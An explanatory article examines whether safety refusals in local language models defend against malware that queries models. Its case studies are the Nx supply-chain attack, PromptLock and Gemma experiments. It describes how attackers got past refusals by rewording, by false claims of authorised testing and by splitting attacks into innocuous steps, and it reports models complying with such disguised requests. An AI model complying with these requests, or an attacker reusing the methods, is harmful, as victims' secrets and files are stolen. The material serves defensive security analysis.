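# Refusals in local language models as a defence against LLM-enabled malware

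## What is LLM-enabled malware, and where could a refusal stop it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write computer code and sort documents on request. Malware is software built to spy on a computer, steal from it or damage it. In 2025, security researchers began to report malware that queries a language model during an attack. This is usually called LLM-enabled malware. The model may write the next piece of code, choose the next action or pick out the files worth stealing.

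Developers train most widely used models to decline harmful requests. This training is called safety alignment, and an answer that declines is called a refusal. If malware relies on a model for part of its work and the model refuses, the malware cannot do that part. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed in *Living Off the LLM* that organisations count refusals among their defences. Whether a refusal can have any effect depends first on when the attacker uses the model, and then on where the model runs.

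### Malware written with a model, and malware that queries one

A criminal can ask a language model for code, then test and release it, as any programmer might. Talos, the threat intelligence group of the network company Cisco, studied prompt histories from coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. The hackers had used the tools to write malware, among other things, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Malware written this way is ordinary software that runs without an AI model, so no refusal on the victim's side can stop it. A refusal could have mattered earlier, when the attacker requested the code, but the attacker chose which model to ask.

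LLM-enabled malware needs access to a model after it reaches a victim's computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first examples Google had found. PROMPTFLUX uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own source code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in testing and could not yet compromise a victim. PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine, uses a model to generate the commands it runs to collect documents and system information. Refusals by a model on the victim's computer can affect only malware that sends requests to a model while it runs.

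Published counts often mix the two. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026), which describes Talos's toolkit for hunting such samples, defines "AI-integrated malware" to include programs that attack AI systems as well as programs that use them. McBroom (2026) analysed 405 samples for the security company Palo Alto Networks in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*. The samples ranged from programs with fake AI branding to model-written code to programs that act in a loop with a model. Only 12 of the 405 turned up on computers that the company's software protects. The rest, about 97%, appeared only in sandboxes (isolated test machines) and on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The 12 detections cover only one company's customers, but most of the collection was proof-of-concept code, security testing and researchers' own submissions, and only part of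 it was malware that queries a model while running.

### Where the model runs

Three arrangements look alike in news reports because in each one a program on the victim's computer sends text to a model and acts on the reply. They differ in who can interfere.

| Arrangement | Who can see the requests | Who can cut off access | Who controls the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model: runs on a provider's servers | The provider. The victim's network monitoring can see that traffic is going to an AI service | The provider, by closing an account or cancelling a key; the victim's organisation, by blocking the service | The provider |
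| Locally installed AI tool that calls a hosted model | The provider, to whom the requests appear to come from the victim | The provider, by suspending the victim's account; the organisation, by removing the tool | The provider controls the model. The user, or an intruder with the user's access, controls the tool |
| Local model: stored and run on the victim's own computer | Nobody outside the computer. The owner can, if the owner has set up logging | The owner, by disabling or deleting the model | Whoever controls the computer |

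The provider of a hosted model can act against malware that uses it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX, and used what it learned to train Gemini to refuse such requests. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) notes that a payment method also leaves a trail for investigators. The malware must also identify itself to the provider, often with a key, a password-like string that its author has built into the program. Attackers can use leaked or stolen keys, but keys do not last. Fishbein and a colleague collected 647 from files on VirusTotal, and about 99.5% no longer worked. Free accounts are a better source of access for attackers, since many providers require only a disposable email address. If a provider closes one of these accounts, the attacker may open another.

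The embedded keys and prompts also help defenders find the malware. Researchers who searched for them found MalTerminal, which SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* calls potentially the earliest known example of LLM-enabled malware. In September 2026, *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) analysed a more elaborate example, a Windows program that has up to four hosted models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, vote on its next action. Talos has no confirmation that anyone has deployed it, and never saw the whole system run because the publicly available copy contained only placeholder keys.

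A model can be hosted even when its weights, the numbers that make it up, are free to download. PROMPTSTEAL uses Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model that anyone could run at home, but it uses the copy on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The malware's access to that copy can therefore be cut off, as with any other hosted model.

Conversely, malware that uses a locally installed AI tool can appear to rely on a local model when the model is usually hosted. QUIETVAULT, a program that steals developers' login tokens, looks for AI command-line tools already on the infected machine and uses them to search for more secrets. The tool is on the victim's disk and the malware carries no key of its own, but the tool usually sends its requests to a hosted model, and any refusal comes from there. As Fishbein notes, the attacker is in effect using the victim's open session. If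 the provider closes the account to end the abuse, it cuts off a paying customer.

Only a local model runs without any provider involved. A common way to run one is Ollama, a free program that by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on and requires no login. Any other program on that computer can therefore use the model too. The prototype ransomware PROMPTLOCK sends its requests to a model through Ollama. If the owner changes the settings so that other machines can connect, and the computer is open to the internet, strangers can also use the model, much as they would a hosted model but with no provider watching. Fishbein cites a survey that found more than 175,000 hosts exposed in this way.

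Until recently, a computer had a local model only if an enthusiast or developer had installed one. Fleshman and Lucas (2026), in *Living off the Local Model*, point out that Google's Chrome browser now downloads one, Gemini Nano, to ordinary desktops, and that Microsoft is building its small Phi models into the Edge browser and some Windows PCs. The owner may not know the model is there. Once it is on the disk, Fleshman and Lucas write, there is no API key to revoke, no provider looking for abuse and no network traffic to block. The organisation has only its own policy and whatever its monitoring can see on the machine.

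These small models are weak by the standards of 2026, but they can do useful work for an intruder. In a test on 500 source-code files, half containing real passwords or keys and half containing convincing decoys, Gemini Nano flagged 93% of the files with real secrets, though about a third of the files it flagged were false alarms. On a simulated multi-step theft, it succeeded in 60% of trials when Fleshman and Lucas gave it only a goal, and in 41 of 50 (82%) when they gave it a written plan and kept a checklist for it. The model's role is modest, since it reads the files while the attacker does the planning, but without it the attacker would have to send the victim's files elsewhere or have a person go through them.

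### Living off the land

Attackers who use a model the victim already has are extending an established practice called living off the land, in which they work with legitimate tools already on a computer instead of bringing malicious ones. A guide to the practice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) and partner agencies in several countries includes the example of PsExec, a utility administrators use to run programs on other computers across a network. Because administrators use it every day, organisations often exempt it from their security rules, and the exemptions are often too broad. An intruder on one machine can then use PsExec to move to the next, and security software has difficulty distinguishing this from the tool's normal use.

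A local model has the same attractions to an attacker. It comes from a known vendor, the organisation may have approved it, and people routinely use it for innocent work. But a language model may refuse a request, whereas PsExec carries out any valid command from a user with the right permissions. The whole argument about refusals depends on this difference.

### How a model comes to refuse

A model learns to refuse through training, not from a written list of forbidden acts. Training starts with text prediction, which gives the model its knowledge, including how attacks work. Developers then train it on sample requests paired with the answers they want, including harmful requests paired with polite refusals. Usually, people or other models then score the model's answers, and further training favours the kind that scored well. These later stages adjust the weights so that the model is more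 likely to refuse when the input resembles the harmful examples, but they leave its knowledge of attacks in place.

The result is a learned tendency to refuse rather than an enforced rule. An operating system checks a file's permissions before letting a program open it, whereas a model's response depends on all the text it is given, including any excuse the user offers. Google's researchers saw Gemini refuse to help an attacker with a compromised system, then give useful help after the attacker falsely claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. The model could not check the claim, and many people who make such claims are telling the truth. Tendencies also differ between models because each developer chooses its own training examples and scoring.

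Providers of hosted models can add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests or answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Google strengthened both its classifiers and the model after cases like this one. A downloaded open-weight model usually has no safeguard beyond its training unless its owner installs a filter.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose that an office worker keeps a local model for summarising documents, and opens a malicious attachment.

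1. **Access gained.** The attacker's program starts to run with the worker's permissions. It can already read whatever the worker can read.
2. **Model found.** The program looks for a model on the computer. Its author could not know beforehand which one it would find, or whether it would find any.
3. **Request sent.** The program sends the model a request that the author prepared in advance, perhaps for a piece of code, perhaps for an opinion on which documents are valuable. **This is the one point where a refusal acts:** the model answers the request or declines it.
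4. **Answer used.** If the model has complied, the program runs the code or copies the chosen documents.

Everything from the second step onwards is what security researchers call post-exploitation, the work an attacker does after getting in. A refusal therefore comes too late to keep the intruder out. It doesn't remove the intruder or revoke any permissions, and the program can still try something else. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* described malware that can switch models after a refusal or skip the AI step. How much a refusal hurts the attacker depends on how much the program needed the answer.

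### Boundaries, features and defence in depth

Security engineers have terms for protections that are useful but incomplete. Microsoft sets out its own in the *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised in October 2024. Under these criteria, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance when a reported flaw is severe enough and defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature.

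Microsoft defines a security boundary as a separation between the code and data of parts of a system that have different levels of trust. The standard example is the boundary between the kernel, the core of the operating system, and ordinary programs. Microsoft names ten boundaries, including those between users and between a website and the rest of the computer, and nothing counts as a boundary by default. It explicitly excludes some separations that look like boundaries. For example, an administrator who tampers with the main Windows kernel has not crossed a boundary, because administrators can switch off the protections anyway.

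Security features build on the boundaries and guard against particular threats. Microsoft expects some features, such as BitLocker, to be robust. BitLocker encrypts a disk so that nobody can read it while the device is off, and Microsoft intends to fix flaws that defeat it. Other features, which Microsoft calls defence-in-depth features, provide extra protection but may have limits by design. One example is User Account Control, which asks for consent before a program changes the whole system. By default, Microsoft does not issue an update when someone finds a way past it. Microsoft reasons that such a bypass poses no direct risk by itself, since the attacker must also break a boundary or use another technique, such as tricking a user.

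In the debate over refusals, "security feature" is used loosely to mean a measure that makes attacks harder but isn't guaranteed to stop them. Microsoft calls such a measure "defence in depth", and comparing refusals to BitLocker would be misleading.

Chrome's developers exclude attacks by code that already runs as the user from their threat model, reasoning that such code can do anything the user can. Fleshman and Lucas observe that Chrome therefore does not treat access to its built-in model as a security boundary. When Fleshman reported two ways around the check that precedes the model's download, Google marked the report "Won't Fix".

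## What is the argument that refusals are a security feature?

Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, released *Living Off the LLM* in October 2025, and the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in 2026. Most of this short paper is about the threat from malware that uses a victim's local model. In a few paragraphs on refusals, Oesch and colleagues advise organisations that run local models to treat safety alignment as "a security feature rather than merely an ethical safeguard".

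Developers usually train a model to refuse so that its user cannot do harm with it. When malware uses a local model, the user is the victim, and the same training would protect them from the malware.

### The attacker cannot choose the model

A criminal who uses a hosted model picks it in advance and can adjust the requests until they work. Malware that relies on a local model has to use whatever model the victim has installed, such as one of Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama models.

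The argument also depends on models behaving differently. Oesch and colleagues' second premise is that models differ in how firmly they refuse, and their third is that jailbreaks, the inputs that get a model to comply anyway, do not transfer reliably between models. A jailbreak that works on a small Gemma model may fail on a Llama model twice the size, or vice versa.

That leaves the malware's author with four options. The author can prepare a separate jailbreak for every model the program might meet, which takes work. A single general jailbreak is simpler but will fail more often. The program can carry finished malicious code to use when the model refuses, but antivirus software can recognise code that arrives with the malware, so this gives up much of the point of using a model. Finally, the author can limit attacks to organisations that run a model with known weaknesses.

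Oesch and colleagues claim only that strong refusals should require more effort from attackers and make the result harder to predict. They add that this advantage may shrink as jailbreaks improve and people catalogue the ones that work.

This protection could also weaken if victims' computers become more alike. For example, an attacker who can count on finding Chrome's Gemini Nano has much of the certainty that a hosted model would give. Attackers can also test their attacks on their own copies of open-weight models. They don't know which model a given victim has, but the popular ones are few enough to test.

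### Four tiers of exposure

Oesch and colleagues sort computers into four tiers by what an attacker would find there:

1. No local model. The computer is immune to this kind of attack.
2. A strongly aligned model. The attacker needs a sophisticated jailbreak, and some requests may fail whatever the attacker tries.
3. A weakly aligned model. A simple false context is enough to get an answer.
4. An uncensored model. The attacker can ask outright.

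Although people install uncensored models for legitimate reasons, such as writing fiction, Oesch and colleagues advise employers to treat one on a work computer as a potential risk, like development tools or administrators' utilities that an intruder could use. They also recommend monitoring the inputs and outputs of local models.

The first tier is less secure than it sounds. Fleshman and Lucas got past Chrome's download check, so an intruder on a suitable computer may be able to obtain a local model from the browser unless the organisation has disabled the feature.

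The second and third tiers are hard to tell apart, and Oesch and colleagues give no test for doing so. A developer's reputation is a poor guide. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, asked ten models, several of them run locally, to write messages for attacking AI agents. Each request came with a statement that it was for security research, so the experiment comes close to testing the difference between the two tiers.

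The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 refused every request in three of the four categories. (A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, or weights.) Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative, complied every time in two of those three categories and 38% of the time in the third, which called for messages containing secrets such as access keys. Local models from Mistral, Qwen and Google's older Gemma 2 family complied at similar or higher rates. Metere ran the experiment to promote their own security product, and requested attack messages, not malware code. But with 200 requests per category, chance cannot explain a gap between 0% and 100%.

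For the fourth tier, an uncensored model is less likely to refuse but not always more useful. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, tested four standard models and their uncensored versions on 30 security tasks, such as locating a planted flaw or checking that a patch had fixed it. The uncensored version of the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, succeeded in 14.0% of runs, compared with 0.7% for the standard version. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the standard version did better, succeeding in 5.3% of runs compared with 2.0%. The uncensored Llama 3.1 8B could not reliably use the tools.

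Refusals do not explain the Gemma gap either, because the standard 31B model refused none of the tasks. Its uncensored version also did better at ordinary coding. Removing a model's refusals may also change its other abilities, for better or worse. The Oak Ridge advice still makes sense for requests that a standard model would refuse, since an attacker with such a request is better off finding an uncensored model.

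### One refusal, of an impossible request

The paper's evidence is much weaker than its argument. Oesch and colleagues worked with one family of small models, Google's Gemma 3. They give the size as 4 billion parameters when discussing refusals and 6 billion when discussing their demonstration program, so it is unclear whether they used one model or two.

They first asked for a function that lists the files in a directory, and the model wrote it. They then asked for code that would exploit the Heartbleed flaw to spy on WPA3 communications, and the model refused. When they reworded the request, the model complied. This is the only refusal they describe. They do not report how many times they asked, how often the rewording worked or how any other model responded.

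They could have measured a refusal rate with existing tests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen collections of requests for malicious code from 2023 to 2025. In 2024 tests with one of these collections, RMCBench, eleven models refused 28.71% of the 473 requests overall.

The refused request also made no sense. Heartbleed is a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let attackers read fragments of a server's memory. OpenSSL's developers fixed it in 2014. WPA3 is a Wi-Fi security standard from 2018. Exploiting Heartbleed does not let anyone listen in on WPA3 traffic, so the model could not have written a working program even if it had complied.

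Oesch and colleagues credit the model with correctly identifying malicious intent. That may be right, since someone who asks to spy on communications probably means harm, but the model may simply have reacted to words such as "exploit" and "spy". In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests, most of them impossible to satisfy as written. The models refused 31% and wrote baseless code for 54%. The response depended on whether the request looked suspicious. The models caught 86% of misspelled names of software packages, but when a package was fictional and its name looked normal, they invented code for it 94% of the time. These requests were not malicious, so the experiment cannot settle what happened inside Gemma, but it does give a reason not to infer much understanding from a single refusal.

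The successful jailbreak proves just as little. Gemma answered the reworded request after refusing the original, but any code it produced cannot have done what the request described, and nobody learned whether an attacker would have got anything usable.

The demonstration program is a bigger problem for the claim, because it was the one complete attack in the paper and it succeeded using Gemma, a standard model that had been through safety training. The malware secretly deleted files from a dataset used to train a model, and it set itself to restart whenever the computer did. Gemma wrote the code for finding the files, deleting them and restarting. The program included a prepared jailbreak, but Oesch and colleagues also found that small, ordinary programming tasks were less likely to trigger refusals. Gemma readily wrote the restart code, for instance.

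### How much is the attacker's uncertainty worth?

Other researchers tested the Oak Ridge team's assumption in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025), which reports how often models refused malware requests disguised with eleven jailbreak methods. The results support the third premise. With one method, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 99% of requests and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 18%. With another, Llama 3 8B refused 70% and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B refused 31%.

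This variation protects victims only if the attacker has no single method that works fairly well on every model. For a rough calculation from the same results, suppose that half of all victims have the smaller Llama model and half have the larger. An attacker who knew which model each victim had, and used the best of the eleven methods for it, would meet a refusal 19.3% of the time. An attacker who didn't know, and used the best all-round method on both, would meet one 21.2% of the time, about two percentage points more often.

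If GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are added in equal shares, the attacker's disadvantage from not knowing the model rises to about nine percentage points (31.6% against 22.7%). Those two are hosted models, so malware won't find them on a victim's disk, but the comparison suggests that uncertainty gives more protection when victims' models come from different developers. All four models date from 2024, and an answer that is not a refusal may still be useless code. Even so, most of the protection in these figures comes from the refusals themselves, and little comes from the attacker's uncertainty about the model.

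Small models can refuse firmly, which matters because most personal computers can run only small models. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a test built on categories of crime in US law, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of requests, depending on the attack method. When it complied, it could give structured, step-by-step answers about as specific as those of larger models. This is some of the better evidence for the Oak Ridge position, because the refusals withheld answers an attacker could have used.

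### Three conditions

The claim that survives is a comparison. When malware needs help from the model it finds, a model that refuses robustly will defeat some attacks that would have succeeded with a weakly aligned or uncensored one. For that to hold, three things must be true:

1. The attacker depends on the victim's model.
2. The attacker can only send it requests.
3. The attacker must ask for something recognisably harmful.

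The first condition fails if the program can call a hosted model, carry finished code or bring its own model. Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters for the last of these options and judged them too demanding for widespread use in malware, though they expect that to change.

The second condition concerns whether an intruder can alter the model, or the software that runs it, so that the model stops refusing. This depends on the permissions the intruder has gained. Oesch and colleagues consider attackers who word their requests cleverly, but not attackers who make such changes.

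Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, explain why the third condition is so demanding. Some harm lies in the text a model produces, such as instructions for a crime, and a model can learn to withhold that text because it is harmful whoever asks. Other harm occurs when an action exceeds the permission behind it. Li and Zhao write this as auth(*a*) ⊈ *A*, where auth(*a*) is the authority that action *a* uses and *A* is the authority the user granted. The model never sees *A*, so refusal training cannot teach it to check whether an action stays within that authority.

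Li and Zhao write about AI agents that act on a user's behalf, but their distinction fits the Oak Ridge demonstration well. Code that deletes files is ordinary. It became part of an attack because the person who wanted the files deleted had no right to delete them, and Gemma had no way to detect that.

### Responses from other researchers and companies

Explicit support for the claim is hard to find. Fleshman and Lucas, whose experiments with Gemini Nano are the closest follow-up, cite the Oak Ridge paper for the threat it describes. They recommend policy settings, monitoring and changes to browsers as defences, but do not include refusals.

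Metere rejects the idea that refusals guarantee security, partly because they vary so much between versions of a model and partly because compliant models are easy to obtain. The availability of compliant models matters less in the case that Oesch and colleagues describe, where the attacker cannot choose the model.

*The Fable recall puts the spotlight in the wrong place*, from the AI security company Pillar Security, goes further. It argues that refusals cannot serve as a defence layer at all, because the model is itself under attack and would have to screen input that the attacker controls. Pillar's main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Its objection is a good reason not to rely on refusals alone, but it doesn't show that they are worthless as one layer among several. Spam filters also screen text that the attacker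 wrote, and they stop a good deal of it.

Sources also differ on whether to call a refusal a security boundary. 0DIN, which rewards people for finding flaws in AI models, lists jailbreaks in its programme's scope under the heading *Security boundary* but rates their severity as low. By Microsoft's definition, a refusal would not be a boundary. Oesch and colleagues call it "a layer of defense" instead.

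The sharpest practical disagreement is over uncensored models. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* tells security teams that an advantage of hosting a model themselves is that they can pick any model they need, "guardrails included or not". Talos is concerned that a model with guardrails might refuse defenders' legitimate work, while Oesch and colleagues worry that an intruder might find an uncensored one. An organisation can follow both pieces of advice by keeping the uncensored model on a restricted server for the security team and off everyone else's computers.

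## When malware has asked, did models refuse, and did it matter?

Published accounts of LLM-enabled malware usually describe its requests but not how often the model refuses them. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group published two of the requests in PROMPTSTEAL, the malware APT28 used against Ukraine. One is for commands that gather information about the computer, and the other is for commands that copy documents into a folder. Either could have come from a system administrator doing routine work, and Google mentions no refusals.

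Figures are available for two cases from August 2025. One is a real attack on users of Nx, a programming tool. The other is Ransomware 3.0, a New York University (NYU) prototype that briefly became famous as PromptLock. Neither quite matches the situation Oesch and colleagues describe, in which malware uses a local model that it finds on the victim's computer. The Nx malware used whatever AI tools the victims had, but those tools called hosted models. The NYU prototype used open-weight models, but the researchers chose them and ran them on a separate machine.

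### The Nx attack

Nx is a tool for building and testing software. Developers install it about six million times a week from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account, an attacker exploited a flaw in the project's automated workflows and stole the access token for publishing new versions. On 26 August 2025 the attacker published malicious versions, which stayed on npm for about four hours. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they already trust.

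When installed, each malicious version ran a script, the malware that Google calls QUIETVAULT. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) analysed the script in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. Its ordinary code, which needed no model, collected the victim's GitHub token, npm settings and environment variables (settings that programs share, often including passwords and keys). It then created a public project under the victim's account on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and uploaded everything there.

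The script also used a model to search the disk for other files that might hold secrets, such as private keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It checked for three command-line AI tools (Claude Code, Google's Gemini tool and Amazon Q), ran any it found with permission checks turned off, and prompted them to write a list of promising files. The script then read the listed files itself and added their contents to the upload.

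Because the tools called hosted models, any refusal came from the provider's model or the filters around it. The upload included the tools' replies as well as the stolen data, so researchers could count refusals afterwards.

### Where the AI search failed

The fullest analysis is Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, from a cloud security company. More than 1,700 users had secrets published, and Wiz collected the data for over a thousand of these cases. The AI search needed three things to go right:

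1. **A working tool.** About half of the victims had at least one of the three tools. Most of these had Claude. Roughly 15% of all victims had Gemini and 5% had Q. Some tools were out of credit or had login or set-up problems.
2. **A model that accepted the request.** Claude refused in almost a quarter of interactions. Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often.
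3. **A search in the right place.** Gemini's tool restricts itself to its working folder by default, and this stopped almost a quarter of Gemini interactions. In many other cases, across all three tools, the search covered only Nx's own folder and found the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

Overall, the AI step got data out in under a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files it produced contained fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms.

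The "under a quarter" figure appears to be a share of all victims, including those without an AI tool, because Wiz found uploaded files in 250 of its thousand or more cases. If so, up to half of the victims who had a tool lost some files through it, though many of those files were worthless.

GitGuardian (2025), a company that scans GitHub for leaked secrets, found an AI tool on 33% of compromised systems, compared with Wiz's half. Of the 366 systems where the malware called a tool, 95 (26%) produced the list of files. The two companies used different collections of leaked data, and neither explains how it determined that a tool was present.

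GitGuardian, which had examined a real attack, attributes many of the failures to refusals and suggests that these "may represent an unintentional but valuable security control". The Oak Ridge paper took a similar position two months later. But GitGuardian probably overstates the effect of refusals. If models refused on a quarter of the 366 systems, in line with Wiz's figure for Claude, refusals would account for about 90 of the 271 failures. Set-up problems and searches in the wrong folder would have to explain most of the rest. For Gemini, the folder restriction probably stopped more requests than refusals did.

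The refusals did not alert the victims either. The model replied to the script, which carried on with the theft. When Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations whose data had leaked, the vast majority said they had not known about the leak.

### Four versions of the request

The Nx attacker changed the request to the AI tools three times in about two hours. For *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) ran all four versions through Claude and Gemini on a test Mac, with permission checks turned off as in the attack.

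| Version of the request | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Openly sought cryptocurrency wallets and keys | Refused every time | Complied every time, listing 37,810 files in one run |
| Claimed to be authorised security testing | Complied, listing 181,071 files | Searched only an empty folder in one run; listed about 408,000 files in another |
| Presented as a plain file search | Produced a useful list in 2 of 10 runs; folder limits, not refusals, stopped the others | Never succeeded, because of folder limits |
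| Plain search for configuration files | Listed 89 files per run, though McCarty's summary gives a 50% success rate | Succeeded in some runs; folder limits interfered in others |

The task was much the same in all four versions: to search the disk and write down file names. Claude refused only the version that named wallets and private keys. It had no way to distinguish the others from requests by a developer tidying up a computer.

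In these tests, a run succeeds if it produces a list, even one too long to be much use. Someone who steals 408,000 files still has to find the secrets in them. In the real attack, the AI tools found fewer than one valid secret for every 200 files.

McCarty's tests conflict with Wiz's account on one point. Wiz reports that when the attacker added a mention of penetration testing to the request, models refused because of it (a penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses). McCarty's copy of Claude complied with that version. Both reports may be accurate, since McCarty used one computer and a handful of runs, and a model can answer the same request differently from one run to the next. Wiz's evidence deserves more weight because it comes from many real victims, but Wiz does not give refusal rates for each version, so it is unclear how much the phrase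 hurt the attacker.

The results support one part of the Oak Ridge argument. Claude always refused the version that Gemini always obeyed, and no version worked reliably on both, so an attacker who didn't know which tool the script would find couldn't rely on any of them. Oesch and colleagues hope such uncertainty will burden attackers, but this attacker seems to have made little effort to reduce it. McCarty concludes that the attacker was testing the later versions on the victims. Anyone can install these tools and try a request beforehand, so a more careful attacker would have known which versions failed.

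### How much did the refusals save?

By the available counts, the refusals made very little difference. The attack leaked over 2,000 verified secrets, and the AI step contributed fewer than 100 of them. A quarter of requests were refused. If those requests had been as productive as the rest, full compliance would have raised the AI step's yield by about a third, or some 30 secrets.

That estimate could be too low, because Claude most firmly refused the request for wallets and keys, and a single wallet may be worth more than dozens of passwords. But Gemini complied with the same request in McCarty's tests, and Wiz had still seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, so there is no sign that refusals prevented a large loss.

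The tokens the ordinary code stole did far more damage. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the uploads. In a second phase, the attacker used stolen tokens to make victims' private code public. Wiz counted over 6,700 exposed projects belonging to at least 480 accounts. GitGuardian counted 10,767 projects and found a further 82,901 secrets in some of them. About 11,000 of those secrets were valid.

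Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes an attack that began with a stolen GitHub token. An employee at one company opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, which triggered an update and ran the malware. The script took the employee's token and also tried to have an AI tool list files on the computer. A group that Google tracks as UNC6426 then moved from the company's GitHub projects into its Amazon cloud systems, where an automated account had much broader permissions than it needed. The group made itself an administrator in under 72 hours. It copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and published the company's private code. A refusal by the AI tool could not have prevented the attack, because the script stole the token without using AI.

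The malware's design made this result likely. It needed the victim's GitHub token to upload anything, so the AI step could only add to a theft that had already succeeded. A refusal would do more to hinder malware that depended on the model for its main task. The victims were also unusual in that they all used a programming tool. In GitGuardian's data, 85% of the infected systems were Macs, and the script quit on Windows. AI command-line tools are probably much rarer on ordinary office computers.

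### PromptLock

In the same month, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malware that locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal but had not seen the program in a real attack, and thought it might be a proof of concept. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that the doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues at the university's engineering school had built it as a proof of concept for research. ESET added a correction on 3 September.

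To avoid downloading a model of many gigabytes, PromptLock connects from the victim's network to a remote server that already has one, according to an Infosecurity Magazine article based on comments from ESET's researchers. ESET's announcement described the malware as using OpenAI's model "locally", which could suggest a model on the victim's own computer, but the model is local only in the sense that the attacker runs it without a commercial provider.

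Similar attacks were already happening. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* contrasts the prototype with a case that Anthropic had disclosed the same month. Criminals had used Claude Code to break into several organisations, steal data and write ransom notes, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts. By July 2026, ThaiCERT's *JADEPUFFER Operation Found Using an LLM Agent to Conduct Automated Ransomware Attacks* (2026) had described a closer match, which may be the first documented ransomware attack that a model carried out from the break-in to the encryption. The NYU prototype starts later, with the attacker's program already on the victim's computer, but its experiments provide a refusal rate for each step, which the reports of real attacks do not.

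### How the NYU experiment worked

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that contains written requests to a model instead of finished attack code. At each coding step, the prototype prompts the model for a short program, runs it and has the model check whether it worked. If it didn't, the prototype prompts the model again. Each request covers one step and reads like ordinary work, so the model never receives a description of the whole attack.

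In a fixed order of steps, the prototype first surveys the computer and lists its files. The model picks out the files that look sensitive and writes code to read their contents. It then chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy the files, and writes the code to do so. Finally, it writes the ransom note.

Raz and colleagues set up three environments: a Windows personal computer, a company server and a small industrial controller. They prepared ten sets of files for each, 30 in all. Each set held 200 to 500 files, including ten sensitive ones such as tax returns, staff records or security keys.

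Raz and colleagues compared two of OpenAI's open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Both ran on a separate machine with two professional graphics processors. They chose open-weight models partly because a commercial provider would have blocked ransomware requests and could have closed the account. They used the models as OpenAI had released them, without removing the safety training or using known jailbreaks.

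### The larger model would not read the files

The models differed most at the step where they had to write code to open the sensitive files and print their contents.

| Environment | Larger model: requests refused | Larger model: runs that succeeded | Smaller model: runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 68% | 20% | 90% |
| Company server | 86% | 10% | 100% |
| Industrial controller | 69% | 40% | 90% |

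The smaller model never refused, at this step or any other. Each success rate comes from only ten runs, but across all three environments the larger model succeeded in 7 of 30 runs and the smaller in 28, a gap too wide for chance to explain.

Raz and colleagues published the larger model's reasoning from one refusal, which was that the code would help someone extract private data. That was a fair reading of the request, and the example is much better evidence of a sensible refusal than the single impossible request in the Oak Ridge paper.

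In one run on the company server, the larger model picked out nine of the ten sensitive files and refused to read them, but still encrypted all nine. The prototype spent about 12 seconds repeating the refused request before it moved on. The victim's files were just as inaccessible as they would have been without the refusal. Apart from the delay, the refusal only kept personal detail out of the ransom note, because the model had no file contents to quote.

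This loss helps the victim somewhat, because a threat that mentions someone's prescriptions or bank statements is more frightening than a generic one. Raz and colleagues present tailored extortion as one of the prototype's main advances, but they scored every ransom note as a success, including those that lacked such details.

A refusal one step earlier, when the model was asked to list sensitive files, would have done more good. The code for stealing, encrypting and destroying files all worked from that list, so without it the attack would have had no targets. The larger model never refused to make the list, but it did refuse to write code that prints private data. Asking for such code is more obviously suspect than asking for a list of files that might need better protection, which is a normal request.

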